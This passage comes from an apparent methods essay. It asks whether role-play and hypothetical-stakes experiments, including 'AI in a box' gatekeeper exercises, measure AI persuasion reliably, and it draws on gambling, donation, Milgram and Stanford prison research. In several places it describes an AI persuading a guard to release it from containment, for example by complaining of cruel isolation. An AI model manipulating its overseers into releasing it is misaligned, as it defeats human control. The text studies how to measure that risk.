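People also tend to take more risks when they gamble with imaginary money. Holt and Laury (2002) ran the best-known test, in which people chose repeatedly between a safe and a risky gamble. The safe one paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one paid $3.85 or $0.10. At even odds the risky gamble is worth about 18 cents more on average, so a person who still prefers the safe one is accepting a lower average payoff to reduce risk. About two-thirds of participants were cautious in this way even with such small prizes. People became much more cautious when Holt and Laury multiplied the real prizes by 20, 50 and then 90, but multiplying imaginary prizes had little effect.

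This suggests that people can't easily imagine how cautious they would be with a lot to lose. It may also explain why many studies find no difference between real and imaginary gambles. If the sums are small, real money may not make people much more cautious.

The studies that find no difference still deserve to be taken seriously. Brañas-Garza and colleagues compared real and hypothetical payments for risky choices in three countries. They made the same comparison for patience, which economists measure by offering a smaller sum soon or a larger one later, and ran those experiments in the laboratory, in the field and online. Fitzgerald lists both projects among recent work that found no statistically significant difference in the average choice, along with a 2023 study of risk by Hackethal and colleagues and a meta-analysis of patience by Matousek, Havranek and Irsova. Kahneman and Tversky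 had given a reason to expect such results, assuming that people often know how they would behave and have no special reason to disguise it.

Studies can miss real differences, especially when they are small, and these studies compared only averages, not treatment effects. But they found no significant difference in several countries and settings, which is decent evidence that, for modest sums, unpaid questions about risk and patience give roughly the right average.

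Gneezy adds that paying people can make the measurement worse. The rules needed to make honesty profitable are often complicated, and participants confused by them give misleading answers. In one experiment on reporting probabilities, explaining the payment scheme pushed the rate of false reports above 40%. In another study, people paid a little for each correct answer on an IQ test did worse than people paid nothing, perhaps because the small sum made the task seem unimportant. A token $10 for keeping an AI in its box could conceivably have a similar effect, although nobody has tested this.

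The strongest result in favour of imaginary stakes comes from a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. In the first choice, you can have $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain million. In the second choice, you can have an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million. Many of the same people prefer the $5 million gamble. According to the standard theory of rational choice, this is inconsistent, because the second choice only removes an 89% chance of $1 million from both options in the first.

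Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, tested versions of this puzzle on students in Nairobi, where large stakes are affordable. The top prize in the high-stakes version was 50,000 Kenyan shillings (about $400), or four to five months' income for a typical participant. Higher stakes made people depart from the theory more often. Choices about large imaginary sums predicted choices about large real sums better than choices about small real sums did. A researcher who can't afford high stakes may therefore do better to ask about large imaginary sums than to pay small real ones.

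Holt and Laury's results conflict with this, possibly because the two tasks differ. Their participants barely reacted when imaginary prizes grew, but their gambles require a fine judgement about how much caution is enough. Allais's paradox depends on how people feel about giving up a guaranteed fortune, which may be easier to imagine. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko reviewed 83 experiments and called the paradox fragile, since whether it appears depends on details such as how the experimenter presents the gambles.

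### Reasoning and care

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether people make mistakes in experiments because they have no reason to concentrate. The participants were 1,236 students in Nairobi. One question described a disease that affects 1% of the women screened, and a test that detects 80% of cases but also wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. When asked how likely it is that a woman who tests positive has the disease, people tend to give figures far above the correct answer of about 8%, because they neglect how rare the disease is.

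Each student first answered questions without payment. They then worked on a different kind of problem for a possible bonus of either 130 shillings ($1.30) or 13,000 shillings ($130), which was more than a month's income. The large bonus made students spend about 40% longer on the problems but hardly improved their answers, and error rates remained between 40% and 90%. The only clear improvement was on a test with tempting but wrong answers, where slowing down helps. Most of the problems evidently required a method that the students did not have and could not work out in a few minutes, even for a large bonus.

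A panel of 68 experimental economists and Harvard students had expected a different result, predicting that performance would improve by about 25% with the small bonus and by another 25% with the large one.

In *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) analysed 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they found that paying for performance had almost no effect outside the laboratory. In the laboratory, the correlation between incentives and performance was 0.07, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

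Incentives can help with tasks that mainly need attention. Camerer and Hogarth describe an experiment in which people recalled 12.0 items from a list when each was worth ten cents, and 9.8 when they received only a flat fee. Extra effort can also hurt performance. In another experiment, people predicted which students would win honours and had a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants mostly relied on the formula and got 66% right. Those paid for correct predictions trusted their own judgement more and got 63% right.

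Incentives reduce carelessness more reliably than they change the average answer. Camerer and Hogarth found that incentives often made answers less scattered even when the average stayed the same, probably because people gave fewer thoughtless, extreme answers. In one study, committees of five voted on a policy, and each member earned more the closer the result was to that member's preferred position. Raising the payment from cents to dollars barely changed the average result, but results varied much less between committees.

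A little extra random variation is a minor problem for most purposes, but a serious one when researchers are looking for a rare event. If one gatekeeper in ten chooses at random because nothing depends on the answer, the release rate will be 5% even if everyone else always refuses.

### Donors, fraud victims and guards

In 1999 Camerer and Hogarth saw little reason to expect very large incentives to have much effect. That view has held up well for reasoning tasks, where stakes of a month's income made little difference. It looks wrong for decisions about risk, and probably for generosity, where larger stakes changed what people chose. How useful these experiments are to AI research therefore depends on the kind of decision participants make.

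The findings apply most directly to donations. People who say what they would give after talking to an AI will probably promise more than they would hand over. Using a small real sum may not solve the problem. Akbulut and colleagues let people donate a $3 bonus, which falls between the £1 at which real money made no difference to generosity and the £5 at which it did. Giving to a cause may also differ from giving to a stranger. List and a colleague found more exaggeration for things that benefit the public than for private purchases, though Murphy and colleagues found only weak evidence of this.

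Investment fraud asks the victim to spend money and take a risk, and people do both more freely with imaginary money. A simulated scam that uses imaginary money should therefore catch more people than a real one would. But the reasoning experiments suggest that someone with real savings at stake might think longer about an offer and still not recognise the fraud. The students in Nairobi had to solve their problems on the spot, though, whereas a real victim may have days to ask a friend or a bank, and Camerer and Hogarth warn that short experiments can miss the benefits of seeking advice. They also say they don't know whether losing money affects people differently from failing to earn it, because university ethics committees strongly object to experiments that impose losses. This is a serious gap, because fraud victims lose money they already have.

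The evidence about guards is much less direct. Most of it suggests that a role-playing guard would release an AI too readily. When nothing is at stake, a guard can be kind or bold without risk. Kindness may have helped pinkgothic, whose AI complained of cruel isolation, and a bored guard may release the AI for variety, like someone betting on the green light. But the ultimatum game suggests the opposite bias, because people give up a principle more readily when keeping it becomes expensive, and refusing an imaginary bribe costs nothing.

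The results on patience have little bearing on containment experiments, and the percentages from the purchase studies can't be converted into rates at which guards would release an AI. Participants in these experiments also mostly chose alone, with nobody trying to change their minds. The students in Nairobi could win or miss out on at most a few months' income, so applying the results to a guard with the whole world at stake is guesswork.

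## When missing stakes change the measured effect of an AI

The experiments on buying, giving and gambling mostly compared average choices. Most AI persuasion studies instead measure how much difference an AI makes, and that measurement can be right even if missing stakes make the average wrong. The relevant problem for these studies is interactive hypothetical bias, in which missing stakes change the measured effect of the AI.

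Researchers often overlook this distinction. Fitzgerald found 46 articles that had cited the projects by Brañas-Garza and colleagues on risk and patience by June 2025. Of these, 15 used the projects to justify relying on purely hypothetical data, although the projects had compared only averages.

### A model with four groups

Imagine an experiment on donations in which chance decides both whether a participant talks to an AI and whether the donation is real. Fitzgerald's model of each participant's choice is

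Y = a + b1·D + b2·S + b3·D·S + error

Y is the outcome, such as 1 for someone who donates and 0 for someone who doesn't. D is 1 for participants who talk to the AI and 0 for the rest. S is 1 when the stakes are hypothetical and 0 when they are real. The error term covers all other differences between participants, which average out to zero because people are assigned to groups at random. Filling in the values of D and S gives each group's average outcome.

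| | Without the AI (D = 0) | With the AI (D = 1) | Effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real stakes (S = 0) | a | a + b1 | b1 |
| Hypothetical stakes (S = 1) | a + b2 | a + b1 + b2 + b3 | b1 + b3 |
| Change due to hypothetical stakes | b2 | b2 + b3 | b3 |

The AI's effect is b1 with real stakes and b1 + b3 with hypothetical ones, so the bias in the effect is b3.

Hypothetical stakes change the average choice by b2 among people who don't talk to the AI and by b2 + b3 among people who do. If E[D] is the proportion of participants who talk to the AI, the bias in the average choice is

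(1 − E[D])·b2 + E[D]·(b2 + b3) = b2 + E[D]·b3

Someone who knows only this total can't work out b3. In an experiment without any AI, E[D] is zero, so the total equals b2 and doesn't depend on b3. Researchers need all four groups to estimate b3.

Two invented examples show how badly the average can mislead. In both, half the participants talk to the AI.

Suppose that 10% of people donate real money without the AI and 20% donate with it, while 40% and 42% say they would donate imaginary money. Then b2 is 30 points and b3 is −8 points. The average donation rate is 26 points too high (30 − ½ × 8), but the AI's effect shrinks from 10 points to 2. A charity that relied on the imaginary donations would expect nearly three times as many donors as it would get, and would dismiss an AI that doubles the number of donors. This could happen if most of the people the AI can persuade to give real money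 would promise imaginary money without the AI.

Now suppose that 20% of people donate real money without the AI and 30% with it, while the figures for imaginary money are 10% and 40%. Here b2 is −10 points and b3 is 20 points. If half the participants talk to the AI, the average is 25% with either kind of stakes, so the bias in the average is zero (−10 + ½ × 20). A researcher who checked only the average would find no hypothetical bias, even though the AI's effect is 30 points with imaginary money and only 10 with real money. Perhaps people ignore an imaginary appeal until the AI gets them interested, and then agree because agreeing costs nothing. If three-quarters of the participants talked to the AI, the bias in the average would be 5 points, although each group would behave as before.

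An AI's real effect on giving may be much smaller than the 10 points in these examples. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found no detectable change in how much of a real £97 lottery prize people chose to donate after discussing it with a chatbot. However, the chatbot was meant to advise people rather than persuade them.

### Three re-analyses

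Fitzgerald hoped to compare the two biases across many published experiments, but few researchers had varied both the stakes and another factor and also shared their data. The comparison therefore covers only three experiments, none of which involved AI.

In a 2018 experiment by Ceccato and colleagues, people divided five euros between an envelope for themselves and one for a stranger. The experimenters varied which envelope the money started in, so some people could give money to the stranger and others could take it from the stranger.

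Fang and colleagues (2021) asked people to choose one of two strawberry yogurts or neither. The treatment was a virtual reality supermarket, which they hoped would make imaginary purchases more realistic.

The third experiment, from the study by Enke and colleagues in Nairobi, tested anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. Each student received a number made from digits of their birth year and phone number. They first said whether, for example, light takes more or fewer minutes than that number to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and then estimated the time.

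The table shows how hypothetical stakes changed the average choice and the effect of each treatment. The 95% confidence intervals are calculated from Fitzgerald's standard errors, which measure how much an estimate would vary by chance.

| Experiment | Outcome | Bias in the average | Interactive hypothetical bias | 95% interval for the interactive bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceccato and colleagues | Share of the money given | +9.3 points | −9.5 points | −19.7 to +0.6 |
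| Fang and colleagues | Chance of buying a yogurt | +18.2 points | +4.9 points | −10.8 to +20.6 |
| Enke and colleagues | Estimate, from 0 to 100 | +6.0 points | +0.02 points per point of anchor | −0.13 to +0.16 |

In the envelope experiment, imaginary money made people more generous but lowered the measured effect of starting with the money in their own envelope. The interval for that change runs from a slight increase to a drop of almost 20 points, so the drop could be very large or absent.

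The yogurt experiment is even less conclusive about whether hypothetical stakes change a treatment's effect. They clearly made people more willing to buy, but they might have reduced the effect of virtual reality by 11 points or increased it by 21. The comparison is also uneven because, outside virtual reality, everyone making real purchases saw nutrition labels, while some people making imaginary purchases saw photographs of the yogurts instead.

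Fitzgerald notes that the interactive bias in the anchoring experiment is 99.7% smaller than the bias in the average. Most of that difference comes from the units, as Fitzgerald partly acknowledges, because the interactive bias is measured per point of anchor. For two people whose anchors differ by 50 points, it is about 1 point, with an interval from −6 to +8. The students also always answered the unpaid question first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

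All three intervals include zero, so none of these experiments proves that missing stakes changed a treatment effect. They don't rule out a meaningful bias either, and Fitzgerald warns against treating a statistically insignificant bias as negligible. They therefore provide little evidence about how large the bias in a treatment effect usually is.

The first of two stronger examples is a 2024 vaccination study by Campos-Mercade and colleagues, which Fitzgerald cites. Incentives based on donations made people less likely to say they would get vaccinated but more likely to do so, and both effects were statistically significant. Yet people's stated and actual choices were strongly correlated, so answers to a hypothetical question can predict who will act and still give the wrong direction for a treatment effect.

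The other example is a follow-up experiment that Holt and Laury published in 2005. Fitzgerald points out in *Money Talks* that average caution did not differ significantly between real and imaginary gambles. But the experiment was testing whether higher prizes make people more cautious, and the answer depended on whether the prizes were real.

### AI advice with and without money at stake

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports three experiments with the four groups that the model requires. About 2,500 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some could see answers from an AI that was nearly always wrong on these questions. People with stakes gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong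 one. Nobody was playing a role and the AI was not trying to persuade anyone, but its answers had a large influence.

In the one experiment that measured confidence, access to the AI raised people's confidence in their answers by 46 points out of 100 without stakes and by 36 points with them, a significant difference (p = 0.006). In the other two experiments, the AI lowered the share of correct answers by 17 and 20 points without stakes and by 11 and 13 points with them. The experiment that measured confidence showed no such difference in the AI's effect on accuracy.

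These analyses were exploratory. The main prediction was that stakes would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that access to the AI would weaken this effect. That interaction was not significant in any of the three experiments. The bias therefore depended on the outcome as well as the treatment. Where it appeared, the missing stakes made the AI look more influential than it was when people had a few cents to lose.

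Fitzgerald has proposed, as a hypothesis to test, a rule that would explain this. Missing stakes should shrink the effects of treatments that change what people stand to gain or lose, and inflate the effects of treatments that don't. The inflation is expected because real money should make people think harder, leaving them less susceptible to irrelevant influences. Wrong answers from an AI didn't change what a correct answer was worth, so the results on confidence and accuracy fit the rule. If the rule also holds for persuasion, as it plausibly does, role-play would exaggerate the power of flattery and fluent wording but underestimate the power of a bribe.

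### Why the bias is so expensive to measure

Suppose researchers divide N people equally among the four groups, and that individual outcomes have a standard deviation of σ, a measure of how much people differ. The AI's average effect across both kinds of stakes is a main effect, which compares one half of the participants with the other half. Its standard error is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

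The interaction is the difference between two differences, so it combines the averages of all four quarters. Its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The bias in the average choice is a main effect. In the envelope experiment, its standard error was 2.6 points, half the 5.2 points for the interaction.

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving one requires four times as many people. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect therefore requires four times the sample. An interaction half as large requires sixteen times the sample, because its standard error must be a quarter of what it was. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) takes its title from this calculation.

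Suppose σ is 30 points and an AI raises donations by 10 points. About 280 people are enough for an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an interaction of 10 points takes about 1,130 people, and detecting one of 5 points takes about 4,500. Half of those 4,500 people need real stakes, so at $100 each, the stakes alone could cost $225,000.

An experiment with only 280 people would have roughly an 11% chance of detecting the 5-point interaction. To be statistically significant, the estimate would have to be at least 14 points, nearly three times the true figure. Experiments this small will therefore usually miss interactive hypothetical bias, and will greatly exaggerate it when they find it.

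Comparing published studies that used real stakes with others that didn't would be much cheaper. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides did this for anchoring in 2021 and found no significant difference. But Fitzgerald objects that researchers choose whether to offer real stakes, and that those who do may differ in other ways from those who don't. If economists pay economics students while psychologists give psychology students imaginary money, the students might respond differently to the same treatment whatever the stakes.

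### Comparing two AI models under the same fiction

Many researchers mainly want to know which of two AI models is more persuasive. If participants meet both models in the same fiction, b2 affects both results equally and cancels out. The measured gap between models A and B is

(b1A + b3A) − (b1B + b3B) = (b1A − b1B) + (b3A − b3B)

The measured gap between two models' persuasive effects is correct if the role-play changes both effects by the same number of points. If it multiplies both effects by the same factor, the gap changes size, but the more persuasive model still has the larger measured effect. For example, true effects of 10 and 20 points might be measured as 5 and 10. Equal distortion is most plausible when the models argue in similar ways, as two versions of the same model might.

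The ranking of two models can reverse when they persuade by different means. For example, model A might be entertaining, while model B argues carefully about the consequences of releasing an AI from confinement. With real stakes, A might raise the release rate by 5 percentage points and B by 15. In a role-play, a volunteer with nothing to lose may enjoy A's company and skim B's arguments, so the effects might be 25 points for A and 10 for B. A safety team that relied on the role-play results would worry more about A, even though B is more persuasive when the stakes are real.

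The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that an AI's effect on attitudes does not reliably predict its effect on behaviour. Across 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation, the effect on people's support for a petition had almost no correlation with the effect on signing it (r = 0.05). Of the eight strategies in their second study, giving people information about the issue was the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures.

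However, with only 15 combinations, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.5. Random error in the estimates also tends to hide any real correlation. The strategies had similar effects on signing, from 16 to 24 points, so there was little difference in rank to predict.

By contrast, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) compared results from 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message and found that the messages' relative effectiveness was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. This evidence is much broader, and it makes it unlikely that rankings change completely from one measure to another, at least for the kinds of message in those studies. Neither source isolates the effect of stakes, though, because supporting a cause and acting on it differ in more than their stakes.

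Comparisons also fail when participants are already close to the highest or lowest possible score. If 97% of bored gatekeepers would release the AI without hearing any argument, even the most persuasive model can add at most 3 points. If every gatekeeper treats refusal as the way to win, every model scores zero. In either case, two very different models can get the same score. Hackenburg and colleagues checked their own measures for a ceiling and concluded that it did not explain the mismatch between attitudes and signatures.

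When a rate is close to zero, whether stakes seem to change the AI's effect can depend on whether researchers compare differences or ratios. In one experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, the rate of "I don't know" answers without stakes was 32% without the AI and 2% with it. With stakes, the rates were 41% and 8%. Access to the AI lowered the rate by about 30 percentage points without stakes and 33 with them, so there was almost no interaction on that scale. The interaction is large when measured in ratios, because stakes quadrupled the rate among people with the AI and raised it by only about a quarter among people without it.

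A popular default answer in the middle of a scale can have a similar effect. Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that more people split money evenly when it is imaginary. Fitzgerald points out that inattentive people who always choose an even split won't respond to a treatment, which reduces its average effect. If two AI models asked such people for imaginary donations, their effects would look more alike than they really are. A pilot study without AI can identify a floor, a ceiling or a popular default, but it can't show whether the models would rank in the same order with real money.

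## What people do when they are given a part to play

A role-play can differ from the real situation in more than the money at stake. Two volunteers with the same sum at stake may behave differently if one makes a choice as herself and the other makes it as a prison guard. The one playing the guard may try to produce the result the researchers seem to want, assume that nobody will be harmed, imitate guards she has seen in films, or predict what a guard would do instead of deciding what to do herself. Social psychologists debated these possibilities in the 1960s and 1970s.

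### Helping the experiment along

People will do pointless work when a scientist asks them to. *On the Ecological Validity of Laboratory Deceptions* (Orne and Holland, 1968) describes an experiment in which people did page after page of additions and destroyed each page as soon as they had finished it. They worked quickly and accurately for long periods. Orne and Holland expected that a secretary asked to type a perfect letter, tear it up and type it again would quit after two or three rounds, but that the same person would probably comply if she had agreed to take part in an experiment.

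In their view, anyone who joins an experiment accepts an unspoken bargain. The experimenter may ask for almost anything for a limited time without giving reasons, and in return promises that the participant will come to no harm. Participants also want to be useful, so they try to work out what the study is about. In 1962 Martin Orne, a psychiatrist and psychologist, popularised the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that reveal what is expected of participants and so shape what they do. These cues include the instructions, gossip about the study, the room and the experimenter's manner, but the most important is the procedure. When the procedure suggests one purpose and the instructions another, people tend to go by the procedure.

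A participant who sees through a cover story has a reason to keep quiet, because admitting it could make the session worthless. The experimenter doesn't want to throw away data either, so both can end up avoiding the subject, which Orne called a "pact of ignorance". A quick question at the end about whether the participant suspected anything will therefore miss many who did.

Demand characteristics can push participants in different directions. A volunteer guarding an imaginary AI might release it if she thinks the researchers want to show how persuasive AI is, or hold out if she thinks they are testing her vigilance. Random assignment doesn't solve the problem, because the cues can differ between groups. Suppose participants who talk to an AI realise that the study is about its persuasiveness, while those who read a leaflet suspect nothing. A wish to help the researchers will then inflate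 the AI's measured effect.

### Trusting that nobody will come to harm

Orne also showed that people will do dangerous-looking things because they trust the researcher. His demonstration arose from an old argument about whether hypnosis can make people commit crimes. In 1939 L. W. Rowland had reported that deeply hypnotised people would throw fuming nitric acid at a research assistant, although the idea horrified them when they were awake. His result seemed to show that hypnosis could override a person's conscience.

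Orne and Frederick Evans repeated the experiment in 1965 and added six people who only pretended to be hypnotised, in front of an experimenter who didn't know who was pretending. Five of the six hypnotised participants threw the acid, and so did all six pretenders. The tasks also included picking up a snake that participants knew to be poisonous and taking a coin out of the acid with bare fingers, and the researchers had little trouble getting people to do them. The researchers had taken every care to protect the participants, who said afterwards that they had never doubted it.

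The sample was only twelve people, but the result explains Rowland's contrast without any special power of hypnosis. People who are merely asked whether they would throw acid at someone have no reason to think it would be safe, whereas people told to throw it can reason that a respectable scientist has presumably made sure nobody will be hurt. Orne also tried repeatedly to get his colleagues to do these things outside an experiment, and none of them would.

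People are less obliging when the consequences are real. Orne and Holland retell an 1889 demonstration by the French psychologist Pierre Janet, whose hypnotised patient "stabbed" people with rubber daggers and "poisoned" their tea with sugar before an audience of jurists and doctors. After the guests had left, some students told her that she was alone and about to take a bath, and should undress. She woke immediately, greatly disturbed. The murders had consequences only in the story, but undressing would have humiliated her in front of the students.

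A more frightening story about the AI in the box can't remove this kind of trust, because volunteers know that researchers wouldn't give a stranger the power to end the world. But people rely on similar trust outside laboratories. Orne and Holland mention drivers who don't check a mechanic's work on their brakes and patients who swallow whatever pills the doctor prescribes. An employee of a real AI company might likewise assume that the company would never let one person release something dangerous, in which case the volunteer's complacency would be realistic.

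### Who believed in Milgram's shocks?

The psychologist Stanley Milgram needed participants to believe that the stakes were real. In his obedience experiments, which he ran at Yale from 1961, the participant played a teacher who had to give a learner an electric shock for every wrong answer in a memory test, raising the voltage each time. The learner was an actor and received no shocks, but the participants believed the shocks were real. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) reported that 26 participants obeyed to the end and 14 broke off.

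Orne and Holland doubted that most participants believed the shocks were real. The experimenter could easily have given the shocks himself, so he had no obvious need for a volunteer. He also stayed calm while a man demanded to be let out of what was supposed to be a minor memory study. Milgram interpreted the experimenter's demands as the pressure of authority, but participants could equally have taken the experimenter's calm as a sign that the man was fine. Orne and Holland compared the participants to a volunteer at a magic show who releases a guillotine blade over someone's neck. The volunteer may laugh nervously but expects the person to survive.

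Obedience fell as the learner came closer to the participant. It was 66% when he was in another room and could only bang on the wall, and 62.5% when participants could also hear his cries. It dropped to 40% when he was close by, and to 30% when participants had to hold his hand. Milgram thought that distance helped people put the victim out of mind, whereas Orne and Holland thought that good actors were more convincing at close range. Both explanations predict this fall, so we can't tell from these figures which is right.

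In 1967, Charles Holland tried to measure belief directly in his own version of the experiment. Under careful questioning, three-quarters of the participants in the standard condition said they hadn't really believed the deception. Holland hinted to a second group that something about the experiment was "fishy", and told a third that the shocks were only a tenth as strong as labelled. Neither group's obedience differed significantly from the standard group's, and an experimenter who didn't know what each person had heard couldn't tell the groups apart. Many participants acted upset because they thought the situation called for it, so visible distress was also a poor guide to belief.

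Holland's results are good evidence that behaviour in such an experiment doesn't reveal what a participant believes. They are much weaker evidence of what people do when they are sure the shocks are real, because most people in his standard group weren't sure either.

Milgram replied in 1972 that 80.1% of his participants had later described the shocks as fully or probably real. Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*, cites that reply but also lists many signs of disbelief from the archives. Milgram's papers, which became available in the 1990s, included an unpublished analysis by his assistant Taketo Murata. Gina Perry and colleagues re-examined it in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*. In 18 of 23 variations, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who did not. If belief made no difference,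 a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

*Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) describes a new analysis of 656 questionnaires. Across all variations of the experiment, 56% of participants defied the experimenter at some point, and those who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times as likely to do so.

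Interviews that the experimenter secretly recorded straight after the sessions support the same conclusion. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) describes a study of 91 of these interviews by Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz. Of the 46 participants who had continued to the end, 72% said at least once that the learner hadn't really been harmed. Just under 60% said they had been following instructions, and fewer than a quarter mentioned the importance of the experiment.

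Participants had a motive for what they said they had believed about the shocks. Those who went up to 450 volts would like to think the shocks were harmless, and those who stopped would like to think they had saved someone from pain. Some of the link between belief and defiance could therefore exist because people adjusted their account of what they had believed to fit what they had done.

In *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, published in Scientific American, the psychologist Laura Niemi and the philosophers Edouard Machery and John Doris also interpret Milgram's data differently. They write that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed in the set-up, and that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. They also ask why people who knew the shocks were fake would have been so upset. One possible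 answer, suggested by Holland's participants, is that they were acting, but it is hard to believe that this explains all the distress Milgram observed.

This disagreement may arise partly because researchers separate believers from doubters differently. Milgram's 80.1% includes people who thought the shocks were only probably real, whereas Perry and colleagues compared full believers with everyone else. Most participants may have leaned towards believing, and even slight doubt may have made it easier to continue.

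Russell argues that doubt about the shocks is no excuse. The learner was behind a wall, so participants couldn't be certain he was safe, and anyone who continued was risking his welfare. In one version each participant came with someone they knew, who secretly agreed to play the learner, and only 15% went to the end. One man in that version told the experimenter he didn't believe the shocks were real, but refused to continue because he couldn't take the chance. Russell's argument is convincing as a moral judgement but less useful for predicting what people would do if they were certain they were hurting someone, because a person who sees a 10% chance of hurting a man has a weaker reason to stop than a person who is sure of it.

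Recordings of Milgram's obedience sessions also offer ambiguous evidence about whether participants believed the experiment was real. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reports that David Kaposi and David Sumeghy checked 136 recordings to see whether participants followed the steps of the supposed memory test. Participants who continued to the end broke the procedure in 48.4% of their shock sequences, compared with 30.6% for those who quit. Those who continued most often broke it by reading out the next question while the learner was screaming. They might have done this because they had guessed that the test was a sham, or because they were desperate to get it over with.

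In an undated note that Russell quotes, Milgram imagined offering fully informed volunteers $100 to be the learner and risk real shocks of up to 450 volts. He guessed that this would make little or no difference to the results. If Perry and colleagues are right about the effect of belief, more participants would have refused to give the shocks. People in an openly fictional experiment, who know that nobody is in danger, would then also go along with harmful requests more readily than they would if the harm were real.

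### Playing a prison guard

Unlike Milgram's participants, who weren't supposed to know that anyone was acting, everyone in the Stanford prison experiment of 1971 knew that the prison was a simulation. According to *Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison*, Haney, Banks and Zimbardo interviewed and tested a large group of male student volunteers and selected those who seemed psychologically normal. They made half of them guards, who worked eight hours a day, and the rest prisoners. The guards harassed and humiliated the prisoners, some of whom became severely distressed. The experiment was meant to last two weeks, but in *Philip Zimbardo's Response to Recent Criticisms of the Stanford Prison Experiment*, Zimbardo recalls ending it after six days because many guards and prisoners had reacted so badly. He and his colleagues blamed the prison environment, since they had chosen ordinary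 people.

Ali Banuazizi and Siamak Movahedi proposed in 1975 that the guards in the Stanford prison experiment had been acting out a stereotype. They asked 185 college students in the Boston area to predict how students would behave in such an experiment. About 90% expected the guards to be hostile and oppressive, but they did not agree on how the prisoners would behave. Fewer than half thought they would be aggressive themselves as guards.

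If outsiders could guess how the guards would behave, the guards could have guessed what the researchers expected of them, but that doesn't show they acted on the guess. Defenders of the experiment replied that harassment seemed worse when guards were alone with a prisoner or out of range of the recording equipment, which would be odd if they were performing for the researchers. Some guards had also offered to work extra shifts without pay. The prisoners didn't seem to be giving a single performance either, since they rebelled within two days and became passive and despondent after the guards put the rebellion down.

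The defenders also pointed out that new guards in real prisons start with little training and rely on what they have seen in films, so acting out a stereotype might be what a real novice does. Banuazizi and Movahedi answered that a real prison has its own informal hierarchies, rewards and ways of keeping order, and that researchers have to show that a simulation works the same way, not assume it. Their argument was stronger, because the evidence that the guards were sincere rested largely on the researchers' impressions. The argument about novices still has some force for AI. Nobody has long experience of guarding a dangerous AI, so the first real guards might also take their ideas from films.

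Archival evidence further weakened the experiment when Thibault Le Texier, in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), found that the guards had received precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners and had not been told that they were subjects themselves. People who think they are helping to run an experiment have an especially good reason to do what the experimenters want. Le Texier also found that participants were almost never completely immersed in the situation.

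In Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment*, researchers who studied the tapes conclude that being given the role of guard didn't by itself make people cruel. They write that the experimenters used psychological tactics to steer the guards. The study is still evidence that people can treat each other cruelly in a role-play, but it can't show that the role alone was responsible.

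Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam ran another simulated prison with the BBC in 2001 and left the guards to decide how to behave. The guards were uncomfortable with their authority and never united. The prisoners did, and eventually overthrew them. Participants then set up a commune, which was already failing when the researchers ended the study early. The men knew they would appear on national television, which gave them a reason to avoid looking like bullies. Even so, ordinary men given the same role in the two studies behaved in nearly opposite ways. An organiser's briefing or the presence of an audience may affect how volunteers behave at least as much as being called a guard does.

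### Acting instead of deceiving

Milgram's experiments made many psychologists uneasy about deception. In 1967 Herbert Kelman criticised its routine use and suggested role-play as one possible substitute. Researchers could ask people to act as if they were hurting someone, instead of tricking them into believing they were.

In 1967, Martin Greenberg used role-play to repeat an experiment by Stanley Schachter, who had found that people expecting painful shocks preferred to wait with others. Greenberg's participants knew the situation was imaginary, but they reproduced some of Schachter's results. Jonathan Freedman objected in 1969 that such studies collect people's guesses about how they would behave, and that these guesses may be wrong. Arthur Miller reviewed the evidence in 1972 and also concluded that role-play was not an adequate replacement for experiments in which participants believe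 the situation is real.

Guesses about how people will behave can be wrong when it matters. Psychiatrists whom Milgram polled were convinced that hardly anyone would go to the end, and Orne's colleagues were just as sure that few people would handle the snake or the acid, but both groups were wrong.

Some defenders of role-play replied that acting is different from guessing, a distinction Movahedi (1977) explains in *Role Playing*. In non-active role-play, people imagine a situation and predict what they or others would do. In active role-play, they take part in a scene as if it were happening. Critics and most supporters agreed that the non-active kind was a poor substitute for an experiment, so the dispute was about the active kind.

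Don Mixon provided the best-known example in 1972. He followed Milgram's procedure closely but used a paper diagram of the shock generator, and his participants knew they were acting. Six of the ten men kept giving stronger shocks, a rate close to Milgram's 65%, but with so few participants the result is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. A later restaging used 14 professional actors who had worked with a director to develop their characters. All were willing to go beyond 150 volts, and they behaved very much like Milgram's participants.

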